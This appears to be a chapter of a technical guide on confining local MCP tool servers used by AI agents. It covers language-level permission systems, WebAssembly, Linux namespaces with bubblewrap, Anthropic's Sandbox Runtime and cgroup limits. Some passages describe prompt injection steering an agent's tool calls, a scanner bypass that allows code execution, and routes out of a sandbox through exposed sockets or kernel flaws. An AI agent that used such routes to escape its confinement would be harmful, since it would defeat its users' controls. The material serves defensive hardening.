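Java's Security Manager was the most ambitious version of this idea. It dates from Java 1.0, when browsers downloaded small Java programs, called applets, from websites. The class library called the Security Manager to check permission before opening a file or a connection. Java 1.2 extended this to let different code in the same process have different permissions. Before allowing a sensitive operation, the Security Manager checked all the code whose calls had led to it, and every part needed the permission. A restricted plugin therefore couldn't gain a trusted library's permissions just by calling it.

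OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), which deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, explains why hardly anyone used it. Developers couldn't restrict just one resource, so they had to work out every permission that their program and its libraries needed. An application that called a library also needed the library's permissions, unless the library's author had written special code to prevent this. The checks were slow enough that Java left them off by default. Many developers who turned them on granted every permission.

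Java's Security Manager took a lot of work to maintain. Mullan and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 486*, count over 1,000 methods in the Java library that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges temporarily. Even getting the local time could require raised privileges, because Java reads time-zone data from a file. Maintainers had to audit each new feature against this permission model. Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager, and a Java program that tries to enable it at startup now stops with an error. A Java MCP server on a current version has no built-in permission system, and Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, virtual machines and operating-system mechanisms instead.

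Java's history is mainly evidence of how burdensome such limits are and how widely they are adopted, and only partly of how strong they are. Deno avoids some of the burden by giving a whole thread one set of permissions, so it never has to examine a chain of callers. However, it does not provide the boundary Java attempted between a server and its own libraries.

| | Deno | Node permission model | Java Security Manager |
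|---|---|---|---|
| Status | on by default | off unless `--permission` | disabled since Java 24 |
| Unit that holds permissions | thread | process or worker thread | each body of code |
| Where the checks sit | runtime functions | runtime functions | over 1,000 library methods |
| Network limit | by host | all or nothing | by host |
| Native code, once loaded | unchecked | unchecked | unchecked |
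| A child process such as git | unchecked | unchecked | unchecked |

### Restricting Python from within

Python has no permission flags, and developers have repeatedly tried to confine Python code with more Python. The usual method is to remove dangerous functions, such as `open`, from the names that the untrusted code can use. But the functions stay in memory, and the code may still reach them through other objects. A program can get from almost any value to its class, from there to other classes, and from functions to the modules they use. The sandbox's developer has to block every such route in every new version of the language, because an attacker needs only one.

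Python's maintainers disabled `rexec`, the language's own module for restricted execution, in version 2.3 (2003) because it had security holes they could not readily fix. Victor Stinner, a Python core developer, built another sandbox, pysandbox, and in 2013 declared it broken by design. Every fix had removed features that ordinary programs needed, and the interpreter's large body of C code offered further ways to escape the sandbox. Stinner recommended running the whole interpreter inside an external sandbox.

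The same approach has reappeared in MCP servers. AWS's diagram server ran Python code supplied through a tool call, after searching its text for a list of dangerous calls. *Arbitrary Code Execution via Scanner Bypass in aws-diagram-mcp-server exec() Namespace* (locus-x64, 2026) reports that the search could miss these calls, because Python code can refer to the same function in many ways and the server left its operating-system module accessible to the code. An attacker who could influence the tool call's arguments could supply code, so the search was the only barrier between the attacker and everything the server's account could do.

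### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust, Go and other languages. Browsers adopted it first, and standalone runtimes such as Wasmtime now run it on servers and desktops. Unlike the Python sandboxes, which had to remove dangerous operations, WebAssembly never made them available.

A WebAssembly program, or module, usually works in one block of memory, called its linear memory. The module refers to locations by their distance from the start of the block, and the runtime keeps every read and write within bounds, so the module can't address anything belonging to the runtime or to another module. The instruction set also has no system calls. A module can call only its own functions and those on a list of imports, which the program that loads the module must supply. If the list contains no function for opening files, the module can't open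 files, even if an attacker controls all of its code.

Useful servers need some access, which the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) provides through a standard set of imports for files, clocks, network connections and the like. The host opens particular directories in advance and gives the module handles to them. The module then requests paths relative to a handle, which builds the third step of the sound path check into the interface. Neil notes that not all WASI runtimes fully support this file-system sandboxing.

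Anything else on the import list can also weaken the boundary. Pyodide, a version of the Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, normally runs inside a JavaScript program and gives Python code access to JavaScript objects. The server mcp-run-python used Pyodide inside Deno to execute an agent's Python code. *When the Python Sandbox Becomes the Weapon*, by kai_security_ai, describes CVE-2026-25905, a flaw in the server, as an attack through the sandbox itself. The boundary between the Python code and the surrounding JavaScript failed, which exposed the MCP server in the same process and the results it would later return. Running the interpreter in its own process would separate it from the server.

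A bug in the runtime can break the isolation it provides. In 2023 Wasmtime's developers fixed CVE-2023-26489, an error in the compiler's address calculation that let a module on common Intel and AMD processors read and write outside its linear memory. A module that escapes has the permissions of the runtime's process, so an outer layer of isolation still matters.

The main drawback is limited compatibility. Someone has to compile the server and all its libraries to WebAssembly, and a package with native components may need substantial changes. JavaScript and Python servers also need a bundled interpreter. WASI has no standard function for starting another program, so the repository server could not run git and would need a library in its place. Some threading and networking code also does not work, and calculations usually run somewhat slower than in native code.

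At least two projects use WebAssembly for MCP tools. Microsoft introduced Wassette in August 2025. It appears to the client as one ordinary MCP server and loads tools as WebAssembly modules that run on Wasmtime. Each module can access only the files, hosts and environment variables that a policy grants it. The 2025 versions of Wassette also gave the agent tools for granting permissions. A prompt injection could influence calls to those tools, so the protection depended partly on the client's approval prompt. The open-source project hyper-mcp works similarly, with plugins whose configuration lists allowed hosts and paths. Neither project can run an existing Node or Python server unchanged.

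### Steered arguments and running code

A sound path check in the server protects Ana's SSH key from an attacker who can only steer an agent's arguments, because those arguments have to pass through the check. It doesn't stop an attacker who runs code in the server process, since that code can skip the check and open the key directly with a system call.

The table compares the two attackers for a server with sound checks. The Deno and WebAssembly columns cover only the stronger attacker, and they describe a version of the repository server that doesn't start git and can access only its project, token and approved host.

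| Attempt | Server checks, steered arguments | Server checks, attacker's code | Deno, attacker's code | WebAssembly, attacker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a private key | stopped | succeeds | stopped unless a link in the project leads there | stopped |
| 2. Write a file that another program runs | open in the project folder only | succeeds | open in the project folder, or through a link there | open in the project folder only |
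| 3. Send the token to an unapproved host | stopped if the server fixes the destination | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| 4. Exhaust memory, processor time or process slots | depends on the tools' limits | succeeds | memory and processor time open | stopped if the runtime sets limits |
| 5. Attack the kernel | no direct route | possible | needs a runtime flaw first | needs a runtime flaw first |
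| 6. Return a false result | only through text planted in what it reads | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Node's permission model belongs in the second column because it isn't guaranteed to stop malicious code. Deno belongs there too once it has permission to run git. For attempt 4, a WebAssembly runtime can cap a module's memory and interrupt a calculation that takes too long, but someone has to configure those limits.

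Checks in the server's code are worth keeping even under stronger isolation, because they can use the meaning of a tool call. The repository server can refuse to push private code to a public repository or to overwrite the main branch. The kernel can't distinguish these pushes from permitted ones, because they are all encrypted traffic to an approved host. It can enforce a folder limit without understanding the tool call, so the server can set that limit in the kernel, for example through Landlock, before reading its first message.

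## Namespaces: limiting what a server can see

A namespace is a Linux kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of a resource, such as the file tree or the list of running processes. The launcher creates the namespace before the server starts, so an attacker who controls the server's code can't skip it as they could a path check.

Most programs on Ana's laptop share one set of namespaces. If the repository server has its own set and tries to open a key in `/home/ana/.ssh`, the kernel looks up that path in the server's private file tree. If that tree has no such directory, the kernel reports that the file doesn't exist, without comparing account numbers.

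### The eight kinds of namespace

Linux has eight kinds. A process belongs to one namespace of each kind, and its children normally inherit them.

| Namespace | What the server sees without its own | What it sees with its own |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | the laptop's whole file tree | only the directories the launcher attached |
| Process (PID) | every process on the laptop | itself and its children, numbered from 1 |
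| Network | Wi-Fi, VPN, and services on `localhost` | a private, empty `localhost` and no route out |
| User | Ana's account, number 1000 | whatever number the launcher chose, even 0 for root |
| Inter-process communication (IPC) | shared memory and message queues of other programs | an empty set |
| Hostname (UTS) | the laptop's name | a name of its own |
| Cgroup | its full position in the laptop's tree of resource groups | a tree that starts at its own group |
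| Time | the laptop's uptime | an uptime with a different starting point |

The first four provide most of the isolation. The IPC namespace covers only certain older mechanisms, and most desktop programs now communicate through Unix sockets, which are connections between programs on the same machine. A server can't see a socket with a file path if its mount namespace leaves out that path. The network namespace isolates Linux's "abstract" sockets, which have a name but no file. The hostname, cgroup and time namespaces hide details that might help an attacker a little. The time namespace doesn't change the calendar date and exists mainly so that administrators can move running containers between machines.

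### Root inside, ordinary user outside

Creating most namespaces requires `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, one of the capabilities, or separate privileges, that make up the root user's power in Linux. But since Linux 3.8 an ordinary process can create a user namespace without it, according to *user_namespaces(7)*, the manual page by Kerrisk and Biederman (2026). The first process in a new user namespace has every capability, but only over that namespace and any other namespaces it then creates. With those capabilities it can build a new file tree or an empty network without Ana having to type an administrator's password.

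The kernel keeps this safe by recording which user namespace owns each of the other namespaces. When a process tries to change the hostname, the kernel checks whether the process has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in the user namespace that owns its hostname namespace. A confined process can therefore change the hostname in its own namespace but not the hostname of Ana's laptop. Some operations, such as setting the calendar clock, loading kernel modules and creating device files, affect resources that don't belong to any namespace. Only root in the original user namespace can perform these operations or mount a disk.

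The launcher must map account numbers inside the namespace to those outside by writing to a file called `uid_map`. Each line has three numbers: the first account number inside, the matching number outside, and how many consecutive accounts the line covers.

```
0 1000 1
```

This line maps root inside the namespace to Ana's account outside it. In *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces*, Kerrisk (2023) shows what happens before a map is written. A demonstration program run from account 1000 reports, inside its new namespace, account 65534, a placeholder for "no mapping", but also a full set of capabilities.

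An ordinary user can write the map only once, with a single line that covers their own account, so Ana can't map the laptop's real root account or a colleague's account. She also has to disable `setgroups`, the system call that changes group memberships, before mapping her group. Some files deny access to members of a particular group, and a process that could leave that group could gain access.

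When checking file permissions, the kernel translates the account number inside the namespace back to the one outside. If "root" in Ana's namespace tries to read the system's password file, the kernel checks the permissions of account 1000 and denies access. But account 1000 is allowed to read Ana's SSH key, so the server can read it too. A user namespace alone therefore doesn't prevent attempt 1. The mount namespace does, by leaving the key out of the server's file tree.

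With a separate account such as `mcp-repo`, the server can still see the key, but the kernel won't let it open the file. A separate account protects better against mistakes, because if Ana attaches one directory too many to a namespace, the server can read her files in it exactly as she can. Namespaces are easier to manage, though, because the user who created a user namespace holds all capabilities over it from outside, so the client can stop the server without a privileged helper.

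### Building the repository server's view

A launcher can confine the repository server in seven steps:

1. The client creates the stdio pipes as usual and starts the launcher, which inherits them. Namespaces don't affect descriptors that are already open, so MCP messages keep flowing, but any descriptor that the launcher forgot to close also keeps working.
2. The launcher asks the kernel for a child process in new namespaces. It can request all of them in one call, because the kernel creates the user namespace first and its capabilities then permit the rest.
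3. It writes the account map. Here `1000 1000 1` is more convenient than mapping Ana to root, since git and other programs find the account number they expect.
4. It mounts an empty file system held in memory, called a tmpfs, and attaches directories to it with bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing directory appear at another place in a tree without copying it. The launcher attaches the system's programs read-only and the project folder writable.
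5. It mounts a fresh `/proc`, the directory through which Linux programs list processes. The fresh copy shows only the new process namespace. The laptop's own `/proc` would go on showing everything.
6. It makes the new tree the root with the system call `pivot_root` and detaches the old tree. The older call `chroot` changes only where path lookups begin. The old tree stays mounted, and a process with enough privileges can get back to it.
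7. It drops its capabilities and calls `execve` to run the server.

Few people need to write this code themselves. Bubblewrap, a small Linux program whose command is `bwrap`, performs these steps from command-line options, which Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* documents. The following script starts the repository server:

```
#!/bin/bash
options=(
  # New namespaces, and no further user namespaces inside them
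  --unshare-user --disable-userns
  --unshare-pid --unshare-net --unshare-ipc
  --unshare-uts --unshare-cgroup

  # System programs and the server's own code, read-only
  --ro-bind /usr /usr
  --symlink usr/bin /bin
  --symlink usr/lib /lib
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
  --ro-bind /opt/repo /opt/repo

  # Fresh process listing, basic devices, private temporary folder
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp

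  # The project: writable, except git's hooks and settings
  --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop
  --bind /home/ana/shop/.git /home/ana/shop/.git
  --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git/hooks /home/ana/shop/.git/hooks
  --ro-bind /home/ana/shop/.git/config /home/ana/shop/.git/config

  # Starting folder, no access to Ana's terminal, exit with the client
  --chdir /home/ana/shop --setenv HOME /tmp
  --new-session --die-with-parent
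)
exec bwrap "${options[@]}" /opt/repo/bin/repo-server /home/ana/shop
```

Ana's MCP configuration names this script as the command. Bubblewrap passes its own environment to the server, so the client should still launch the script with a short list of variables plus `REPO_TOKEN`. Setting the token with `--setenv` would also work, but would put the token on a command line that other accounts on the laptop can normally read.

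The script lists each namespace because the shorter option, `--unshare-all`, continues even if it can't create the user or cgroup namespace. Neither the list nor `--unshare-all` creates a time namespace. `--disable-userns` prevents the server from creating its own user namespace, where it would regain capabilities and could rearrange its file tree.

The four lines for the project deal with part of attempt 2. Git's `config` file and hooks can make git run other programs, so both are read-only. The line that attaches `.git` to itself makes the directory a mount point, which a process inside the namespace can't rename or delete. Without that line, the server could move `.git` aside and put a new one in its place. Git commands that change the config file or hooks, such as `git remote add`, will fail.

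With `--die-with-parent`, bubblewrap's processes die if the client dies. When process 1 of a process namespace ends, the kernel kills every other process in it, including any that left the server's process group.

Most of the work is finding out which files a server needs. If Ana installed Node with a version manager, the runtime sits in her home directory, and the server won't start until she attaches that folder read-only. A server that makes encrypted web connections may need the certificates in `/etc/ssl`. Git can't read Ana's personal settings, so her name for commits has to be in the project's git configuration. Because the network namespace is empty, the server can't push to `git.example.com` unless a proxy outside the sandbox relays that traffic.

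### Why some distributions restrict user namespaces

The capabilities an ordinary program gains inside a user namespace let it call kernel code that otherwise only root could call, including code that configures networks. A bug in that code can let a program that is root only inside the namespace become root on the whole machine. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* says attackers have repeatedly used user namespaces to exploit kernel flaws.

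Ubuntu responded in versions 23.10 and 24.04 by restricting user namespaces with AppArmor, a kernel security module that applies a set of rules, called a profile, to each program. An ordinary program without a suitable profile can still create a user namespace, but AppArmor stops it from using any capabilities inside (Openwall, 2024). Ubuntu supplies profiles that lift the restriction for common programs such as Google Chrome, which builds its sandbox from namespaces.

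*CVE-2026-64531* (Gayathri G, 2026) describes OVSwrap, a 13-year-old bug in the kernel's Open vSwitch code, which handles virtual network switches. Any local user could exploit it to become root. In test results from Openwall (2026), this AppArmor policy blocked the attack on a standard installation of Ubuntu 26.04, but the machine became exploitable once an administrator turned the policy off.

Bubblewrap needs the unprivileged user namespaces that this policy restricts. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* records that Ubuntu's developers decided against a default profile for `bwrap` when they planned the policy. Bubblewrap can start any program in a new user namespace, so a malicious program could launch itself through `bwrap` to get around the restriction.

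On a machine with this restriction, Ana can ask an administrator to add a profile for `/usr/bin/bwrap` or to turn off the restriction for every program. The profile is the better choice, but the developers' objection still applies, because unconfined programs on her laptop could use `bwrap` to reach the extra kernel code. A server inside the sandbox could not, because it has no capabilities and `--disable-userns` keeps it from getting new ones. Ana accepts somewhat more risk from the programs she doesn't confine to confine the ones she trusts least. That is probably worthwhile if she runs most of her MCP servers in the sandbox, but much less so if she sandboxes one and launches ten others directly.

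### Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime

The Sandbox Runtime is an open-source program from Anthropic that builds a sandbox from a settings file, so the user doesn't have to write the bubblewrap options. On Linux it runs bubblewrap. On macOS, which has no namespaces, it uses the built-in sandbox framework, Seatbelt. The kernel checks a process's operations against the rules in its Seatbelt profile. A forbidden file still exists in the server's file tree, but attempts to open it fail.

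Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an optional sandbox built on the same package. It covers only the shell commands that the agent runs. Local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access, as Anthropic's documentation states. To confine a server, the user has to wrap either the whole Claude Code process or the individual server in the Sandbox Runtime's command, `srt`:

```
"repository": {
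  "command": "srt",
  "args": ["--settings", "/home/ana/.config/repo-srt.json",
           "/opt/repo/bin/repo-server", "/home/ana/shop"],
  "env": {"REPO_TOKEN": "..."}
}
```

The settings file for this server could contain:

```
{
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead":   ["/home/ana"],
    "allowRead":  ["/home/ana/shop"],
    "allowWrite": ["/home/ana/shop"],
    "denyWrite":  []
  },
  "network": {
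    "allowedDomains": ["git.example.com"],
    "deniedDomains":  []
  }
}
```

By default, the server can write only to the listed folders and a few temporary ones, but it can read everything on the machine that the settings don't deny. Without the `denyRead` line, the repository server could read Ana's SSH key. Allowing reads by default helps more programs work on the first try, because they can find their libraries and settings, but a user who sets only the write rules won't block attempt 1.

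The Sandbox Runtime blocks network access except to listed domains. On Linux, the server runs in an empty network namespace, and its traffic leaves through a proxy that the runtime operates outside that namespace. Programs that ignore the usual proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't connect. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an outside review of version 0.0.65, notes that the runtime also blocks Unix sockets by default. On Linux, it uses a system-call filter to block them.

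The runtime blocks writes to some files even inside an allowed folder. At the top of the project, these include git's hooks and settings, shell startup files and `.mcp.json`, where a compromised server could otherwise register a new, unconfined server. macOS checks these rules at each write, so they also cover repositories that appear later. On Linux, according to Anthropic, the runtime builds the list of protected files once, at launch. The list reliably covers the top of the project, but the runtime makes only a shallow search for other repositories already inside it. If the server later clones a repository into a subfolder, that repository's hooks are not protected.

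The runtime won't start if its settings file exists but is invalid, or if the file named with `--settings` is missing. The AWS API server, by contrast, kept running without its policy. If the user names no file and the default one doesn't exist, the runtime starts with its strict defaults. When Claude Code's own sandbox can't start, however, commands run without it unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`.

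GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reports that before version 0.0.16 the runtime did not properly enforce the network boundary if the settings allowed no domains. Code in the sandbox could then make requests to the outside, even though an empty list of allowed domains should have been the strictest setting. Trying a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox would have quickly exposed the flaw.

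Grida also found that an application with the package built in can't apply different network rules to commands running at the same time, because each running copy of the package keeps a single set of rules. Starting each MCP server with its own `srt` command avoids this. The runtime's Windows version was still in alpha in the release Grida reviewed.

Inside an unprivileged container, bubblewrap can't mount a fresh `/proc`. The runtime's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` option reuses the container's `/proc` instead, which lets the server see the container's other processes. Anthropic says the option considerably weakens security and recommends it only where the container already provides the necessary isolation.

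The package first appeared in October 2025 and had gone through 51 versions by mid-June 2026, according to DepScope, a package directory. Anthropic still labels it a beta research preview and warns that the settings format may change, so an organization that relies on it should pin the version and test each update. By May 2026, the software developer Simon Willison thought it had matured enough for "a proper go" (Willison, 2026).

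### Common mistakes

**Mounting the home directory.** When a server can't find a file, Ana should find the missing folder and attach only that one. Attaching all of `/home/ana` is the quickest fix, but it restores attempts 1 and 2 almost completely. Attaching the home directory read-only stops the server from changing the shell's startup file but leaves every key readable.

**Exposing a control socket.** Some Unix sockets let a server send commands to a program outside the sandbox, which carries them out with its own permissions. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, effectively gives the server access to the whole machine. Access to the socket for D-Bus, the message system of Linux desktops, can also be enough to start programs outside the sandbox, according to the copy of bubblewrap's README at Foleosoft. Attaching a socket read-only doesn't help, because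 that prevents changes to the socket's file but not connections through it. A server with access to the socket of `ssh-agent`, which holds a user's unlocked keys, could log in to other machines as Ana without reading the key file.

If the server shares the laptop's process namespace, it can list all of Ana's programs and read their command lines, which sometimes contain passwords. It can also kill those programs, because its user ID outside the sandbox is still hers.

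People often let a server share the laptop's network namespace because an empty one breaks the server. In bubblewrap, they do this by passing `--share-net` or leaving out `--unshare-net`. The server can then contact any host, which makes attempt 3 possible again, and it can also reach services on `localhost`. Developers often run databases and debuggers there without a password because they assume only their own programs can connect. A debugger can run code on request, so a server that reaches one may be able to act outside its file tree.

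### The six attempts

The table assumes that the attacker controls the server's code. It covers the bubblewrap script above and the Sandbox Runtime on Linux with the settings shown.

| Attempt | Bubblewrap script | Sandbox Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a private key | stopped | stopped, but succeeds without `denyRead` |
| 2. Write a file that another program runs | stopped in Ana's home, partly open in the project folder | the same |
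| 3. Send the token to an unapproved host | stopped, as are legitimate pushes | direct connections stopped, the rest depends on the proxy |
| 4. Exhaust memory, processor time or process slots | succeeds | succeeds |
| 5. Attack the kernel | possible | possible |
| 6. Return a false result | succeeds | succeeds |

For attempts 1 to 3, this is a large improvement on a plain launch, and it requires no changes to the server's code. The limits also apply to Git when the server starts it, unlike Deno's permissions or path checks in the server. Attempt 2 is still partly possible because the server can change the project's build scripts.

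Attempt 5 remains possible because the server still makes its system calls to the laptop's own kernel. Namespaces change what many of those calls can find, but they leave most of the kernel's code within reach. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* has four entries dated May 18 to 20, 2026. Attackers were already using one of them, Copy Fail, a flaw in an interface that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code. No namespace hides that interface. Ubuntu's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* warns that another of the four could help an attacker escape from a container, which relies on the same namespaces. OVSwrap is a partial exception because it needed capabilities that `--disable-userns` keeps out of the server's reach, but kernel updates are still necessary with that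 option.

Attempt 4 succeeds because giving a server its own view of a resource doesn't limit how much of that resource it can use. A server that starts thousands of processes sees them numbered from 1, but each one counts toward the laptop's process limit. The sandbox's temporary folder also uses the laptop's memory, since it is a tmpfs, which keeps its files there. Bubblewrap's `--size` option can cap the folder's size, but it doesn't limit the memory that the server's processes allocate.

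## Cgroups: limiting what a server can consume

The namespaces around the repository server hide Ana's other files and programs, but the server still uses the laptop's memory, processors and process slots. A cgroup, short for control group, is a Linux kernel feature that counts what a group of processes uses and limits the total. The per-process limits in the careful launch allowed 64 processes with 2 GiB each, but a cgroup can limit the server and all its child processes to a combined 512 MiB.

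### The tree of groups

Cgroups form a tree of directories, normally under `/sys/fs/cgroup`, and every process belongs to exactly one group. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's manual for the current version, describes how a launcher uses them. It creates a group by making a directory, writes limits into files there, and adds a process by writing its number to the file `cgroup.procs`. Part of Ana's tree might look like this:

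```
Ana's branch of /sys/fs/cgroup
├── app             editor, browser, MCP client
└── mcp             memory.max = 5 GiB
    ├── repository  memory.max = 512 MiB   (repo-server, git)
    ├── weather     memory.max = 512 MiB   (weather-server)
    └── ...
```

When a process starts a child, the kernel places the child in the same cgroup. A server and its children therefore share one set of limits, however many children it starts. If the server creates more cgroups below its own, the limits above them still apply.

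To move a process to another group, an ordinary account needs write access to `cgroup.procs` in the destination and in the nearest group that contains both the old and the new one, so a server that has write access only within its own branch can't move its processes out of it.

On a desktop, however, a server can often get around its own limits. Most Linux distributions use systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs, and systemd gives each user a branch of the tree to manage. Ana's account owns the limit files of any group she creates there, so a server running under her account can write a larger number into its own `memory.max` or move itself into the `app` group. The bubblewrap script prevents both because it doesn't attach `/sys/fs/cgroup` or the socket through which programs send requests to Ana's systemd. Without a sandbox, the server needs its own account, or an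 administrator has to own the group.

The launcher should also place the server in its cgroup before the server's code runs. If it moves the server later, any existing child processes stay in the old cgroup, and memory the server has already allocated still counts toward that cgroup.

### The controls

| File | Example value | Meaning | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | `400M` | memory of the whole group | the kernel reclaims memory and slows the group |
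| `memory.max` | `512M` | memory of the whole group | the kernel kills processes if it can't free enough |
| `memory.oom.group` | `1` | treat the group as one unit | a kill ends every process in the group |
| `cpu.max` | `50000 100000` | 50 ms of processor time per 100 ms | processes wait for the next period |
| `cpu.weight` | `20` | share relative to neighboring groups | no fixed limit |
| `pids.max` | `64` | processes and threads | starting another one fails |
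| `io.max` | `8:16 wbps=10485760` | 10 MiB per second written to one disk | writes wait |

**Memory.** When a group's memory use exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel tries to free memory, for example by dropping cached file data, and delays processes that ask for more, but it never kills them for exceeding this limit. Heo recommends `memory.high` where another program watches the group and can step in. If use reaches `memory.max` and the kernel can't free enough, its out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends processes inside the group. By default, it may kill git and leave the server running, or kill the server and leave git running. Setting `memory.oom.group` to 1 avoids these partial kills.

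Neither memory limit covers swap, the disk space that Linux uses as overflow for memory, so a server that leaks memory can fill swap first. `memory.swap.max` limits swap use, and a value of 0 prevents the group from using swap. Both memory limits cover files in the sandbox's temporary folder.

**Processor time.** The two numbers in `cpu.max` are a quota and a period, in microseconds. `50000 100000` allows 50,000 µs of processor time in every 100,000 µs, which is half of one processor, and `200000 100000` allows two processors. All the group's threads share the quota. Under the first setting, four threads running in parallel use up the 50 ms quota in 12.5 ms and then wait 87.5 ms for the next period. A single-threaded task that needs 200 ms of processor time takes about 350 ms under the same setting, because it waits 50 ms three times.

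This cap applies even when the laptop is otherwise idle, whereas `cpu.weight` only matters when groups compete. If `mcp` has weight 20, `app` has the default of 100, and both are using as much processor time as they can get, `mcp` receives 20/120, or one sixth. When Ana's other programs are idle, `mcp` can use all the processor time. On a laptop, the weight is usually the better setting, with `cpu.max` as a fallback limit.

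**Processes.** `pids.max` limits the total number of processes and threads in the server's cgroup. A Node server typically has about ten threads before it does any work. The per-account process limit also counts Ana's other programs, but `pids.max` does not, so the server can run under her account with a limit of 64.

`io.max` can limit a server's disk reads and writes by bytes or operations per second. It identifies each disk by two numbers, such as `8:16`. Programs normally write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. The kernel can attribute those delayed writes to the server's cgroup only on ext2, ext4, btrfs, f2fs and xfs. On other file systems, it attributes them to the root cgroup, where the server's limit doesn't apply.

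### Twenty servers on an 8 GiB laptop

A memory limit doesn't reserve memory, and the kernel doesn't check whether the limits together exceed what the machine has. If Ana's laptop has 8 GiB and she caps each of twenty servers at 512 MiB, the caps total 10 GiB. One compromised server can't use up the laptop's memory, but sixteen servers at their caps would take all 8 GiB, leaving nothing for the kernel, the desktop and the client.

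The parent group therefore needs its own cap. Setting `memory.max` to 5 GiB on `mcp` leaves 3 GiB for everything else and lets ten servers reach their full 512 MiB at once. If their total use exceeds 5 GiB, the OOM killer kills a process in the `mcp` branch, usually the one using the most memory, which may belong to a server within its own limit. Lowering each server's cap to 256 MiB would avoid this, but servers that briefly need more would be killed. `memory.oom.group` should be set on the individual servers' groups, because on `mcp` it would let one shortage kill all twenty.

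Ana can set the parent's cap with `systemctl --user set-property mcp.slice MemoryMax=5G MemorySwapMax=0`. To limit the repository server, she replaces the last line of the bubblewrap script with these:

```
export XDG_RUNTIME_DIR=/run/user/1000
exec systemd-run --user --scope --quiet --slice=mcp.slice \
  -p MemoryMax=512M -p MemorySwapMax=0 -p OOMPolicy=kill \
  -p CPUQuota=50% -p TasksMax=64 \
  bwrap "${options[@]}" /opt/repo/bin/repo-server /home/ana/shop
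```

`systemd-run` creates the cgroup, moves itself into it and replaces itself with `bwrap`, so the stdio pipes keep working. `OOMPolicy=kill` turns on `memory.oom.group`. The first line is necessary because the client passes only a short list of environment variables, which doesn't include the location of Ana's systemd socket.

If `systemd-run` can't reach systemd, the server doesn't start. But if an administrator hasn't given Ana's branch control over a resource, systemd ignores the limit on that resource and starts the server anyway. The branch often lacks control over disk traffic, and on older distributions it also lacks control over processor time. Ana should check that `cpu.max` exists in the server's directory under `/sys/fs/cgroup` and contains `50000 100000`.

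### When the server leaks memory or keeps forking

Suppose the repository server normally uses 100 MiB, and during a commit it starts leaking 20 MiB a second. After about 20 seconds the group reaches 512 MiB. The kernel drops what cached data it can, then kills the server and git together. The client's pipe closes. This shows that the pending call won't get a reply, but not whether git completed the commit, so the client should check the repository before repeating the call. Git may leave behind the lock file `.git/index.lock`, which blocks further commits until someone deletes it.

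Ana's editor and her other servers keep running because the kernel chooses a process to kill only from the group that reached its limit. Without that limit, the whole laptop would run short of memory and the kernel could kill an unrelated program. Debian's *Improve Linux resource management for the unshare executor* describes this problem on machines that build software packages, where a build used too much memory and the kernel killed something else.

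With `memory.high` set to 400 MiB and no swap, the same leak would probably look like a hang. The kernel can't reclaim the leaked memory, so it slows the server more and more as usage rises above 400 MiB, and the call waits until the client times out. For a client that doesn't monitor its servers' memory, `memory.max` alone is simpler, because a closed pipe is easier to recognize than a slow server.

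If the server instead keeps starting processes, `pids.max` stops it at a total of 64 processes and threads. Further attempts return an error, so the server can't start git and the tool call fails or stalls. Ana can still open programs, and the processor limit makes the 64 processes share half a processor. The client can end them all by writing `1` to the group's `cgroup.kill` file, which also kills any children the server is creating at that moment.

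A timeout can't replace these limits, because a server can fill the laptop's memory or process table well before a 30-second deadline. UT Austin's *Sandbox mechanics*, a set of course slides, makes this point and caps an untrusted grading job at 1 GiB, one processor and 128 processes. It also recommends reading the kernel's counters after a failure. `memory.events` counts kills, `pids.events` counts the times the group hit its process limit, and `cpu.stat` records how long the group waited. Ana can use these counters to tell a server that crashed from one that needs a higher limit. The parent's `memory.events` includes its children's events, so she can read it after systemd has removed the server's own group.

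The client also needs to limit restarts, because a compromised server can begin leaking again as soon as it comes back. According to *stdio Process Management*, DeployStack, a platform that hosts MCP servers for teams, restarts a crashed server at most three times in five minutes, with increasing delays after quick crashes. It then leaves the server stopped until someone intervenes.

### How much memory an agent's tools need

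A limit of 512 MB of memory and one processor is a common starting point. Argus' *Container Isolation*, the documentation of an MCP gateway, gives it as the default for each containerized stdio server, and MCP Security Standard's *MCP-DEPLOY-03* uses it as its example. Neither figure is much of a guide to what a particular tool uses.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers ran 144 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real programming problems, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash for the other 111. Each task ran in its own container without resource limits, and they recorded memory and processor use every second.

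The agent program used a steady 185 MB or so of memory, and most of the variation came from the commands it ran. Tests and package installations pushed memory to between 500 MB and 2 GB, with peaks of up to 4 GB, typically for only a second or two. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average. In the Haiku tasks, 95% of test runs added no more than 518 MB. Average processor use was at most 13.2% of one core, so memory limited how many agents could share a machine. Starting the container and the agent and running tools took 55–60% of the total time, and most of that was startup.

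Zheng and colleagues emphasize a memory peak 15.4 times the average (4,060 MB against 264 MB). They compare this ratio with typical ratios of 1 to 3 for other cloud workloads, which exaggerates the difference because the 15.4 comes from their most uneven task. Their evidence that resource needs are hard to predict is stronger. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, and three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different solutions.

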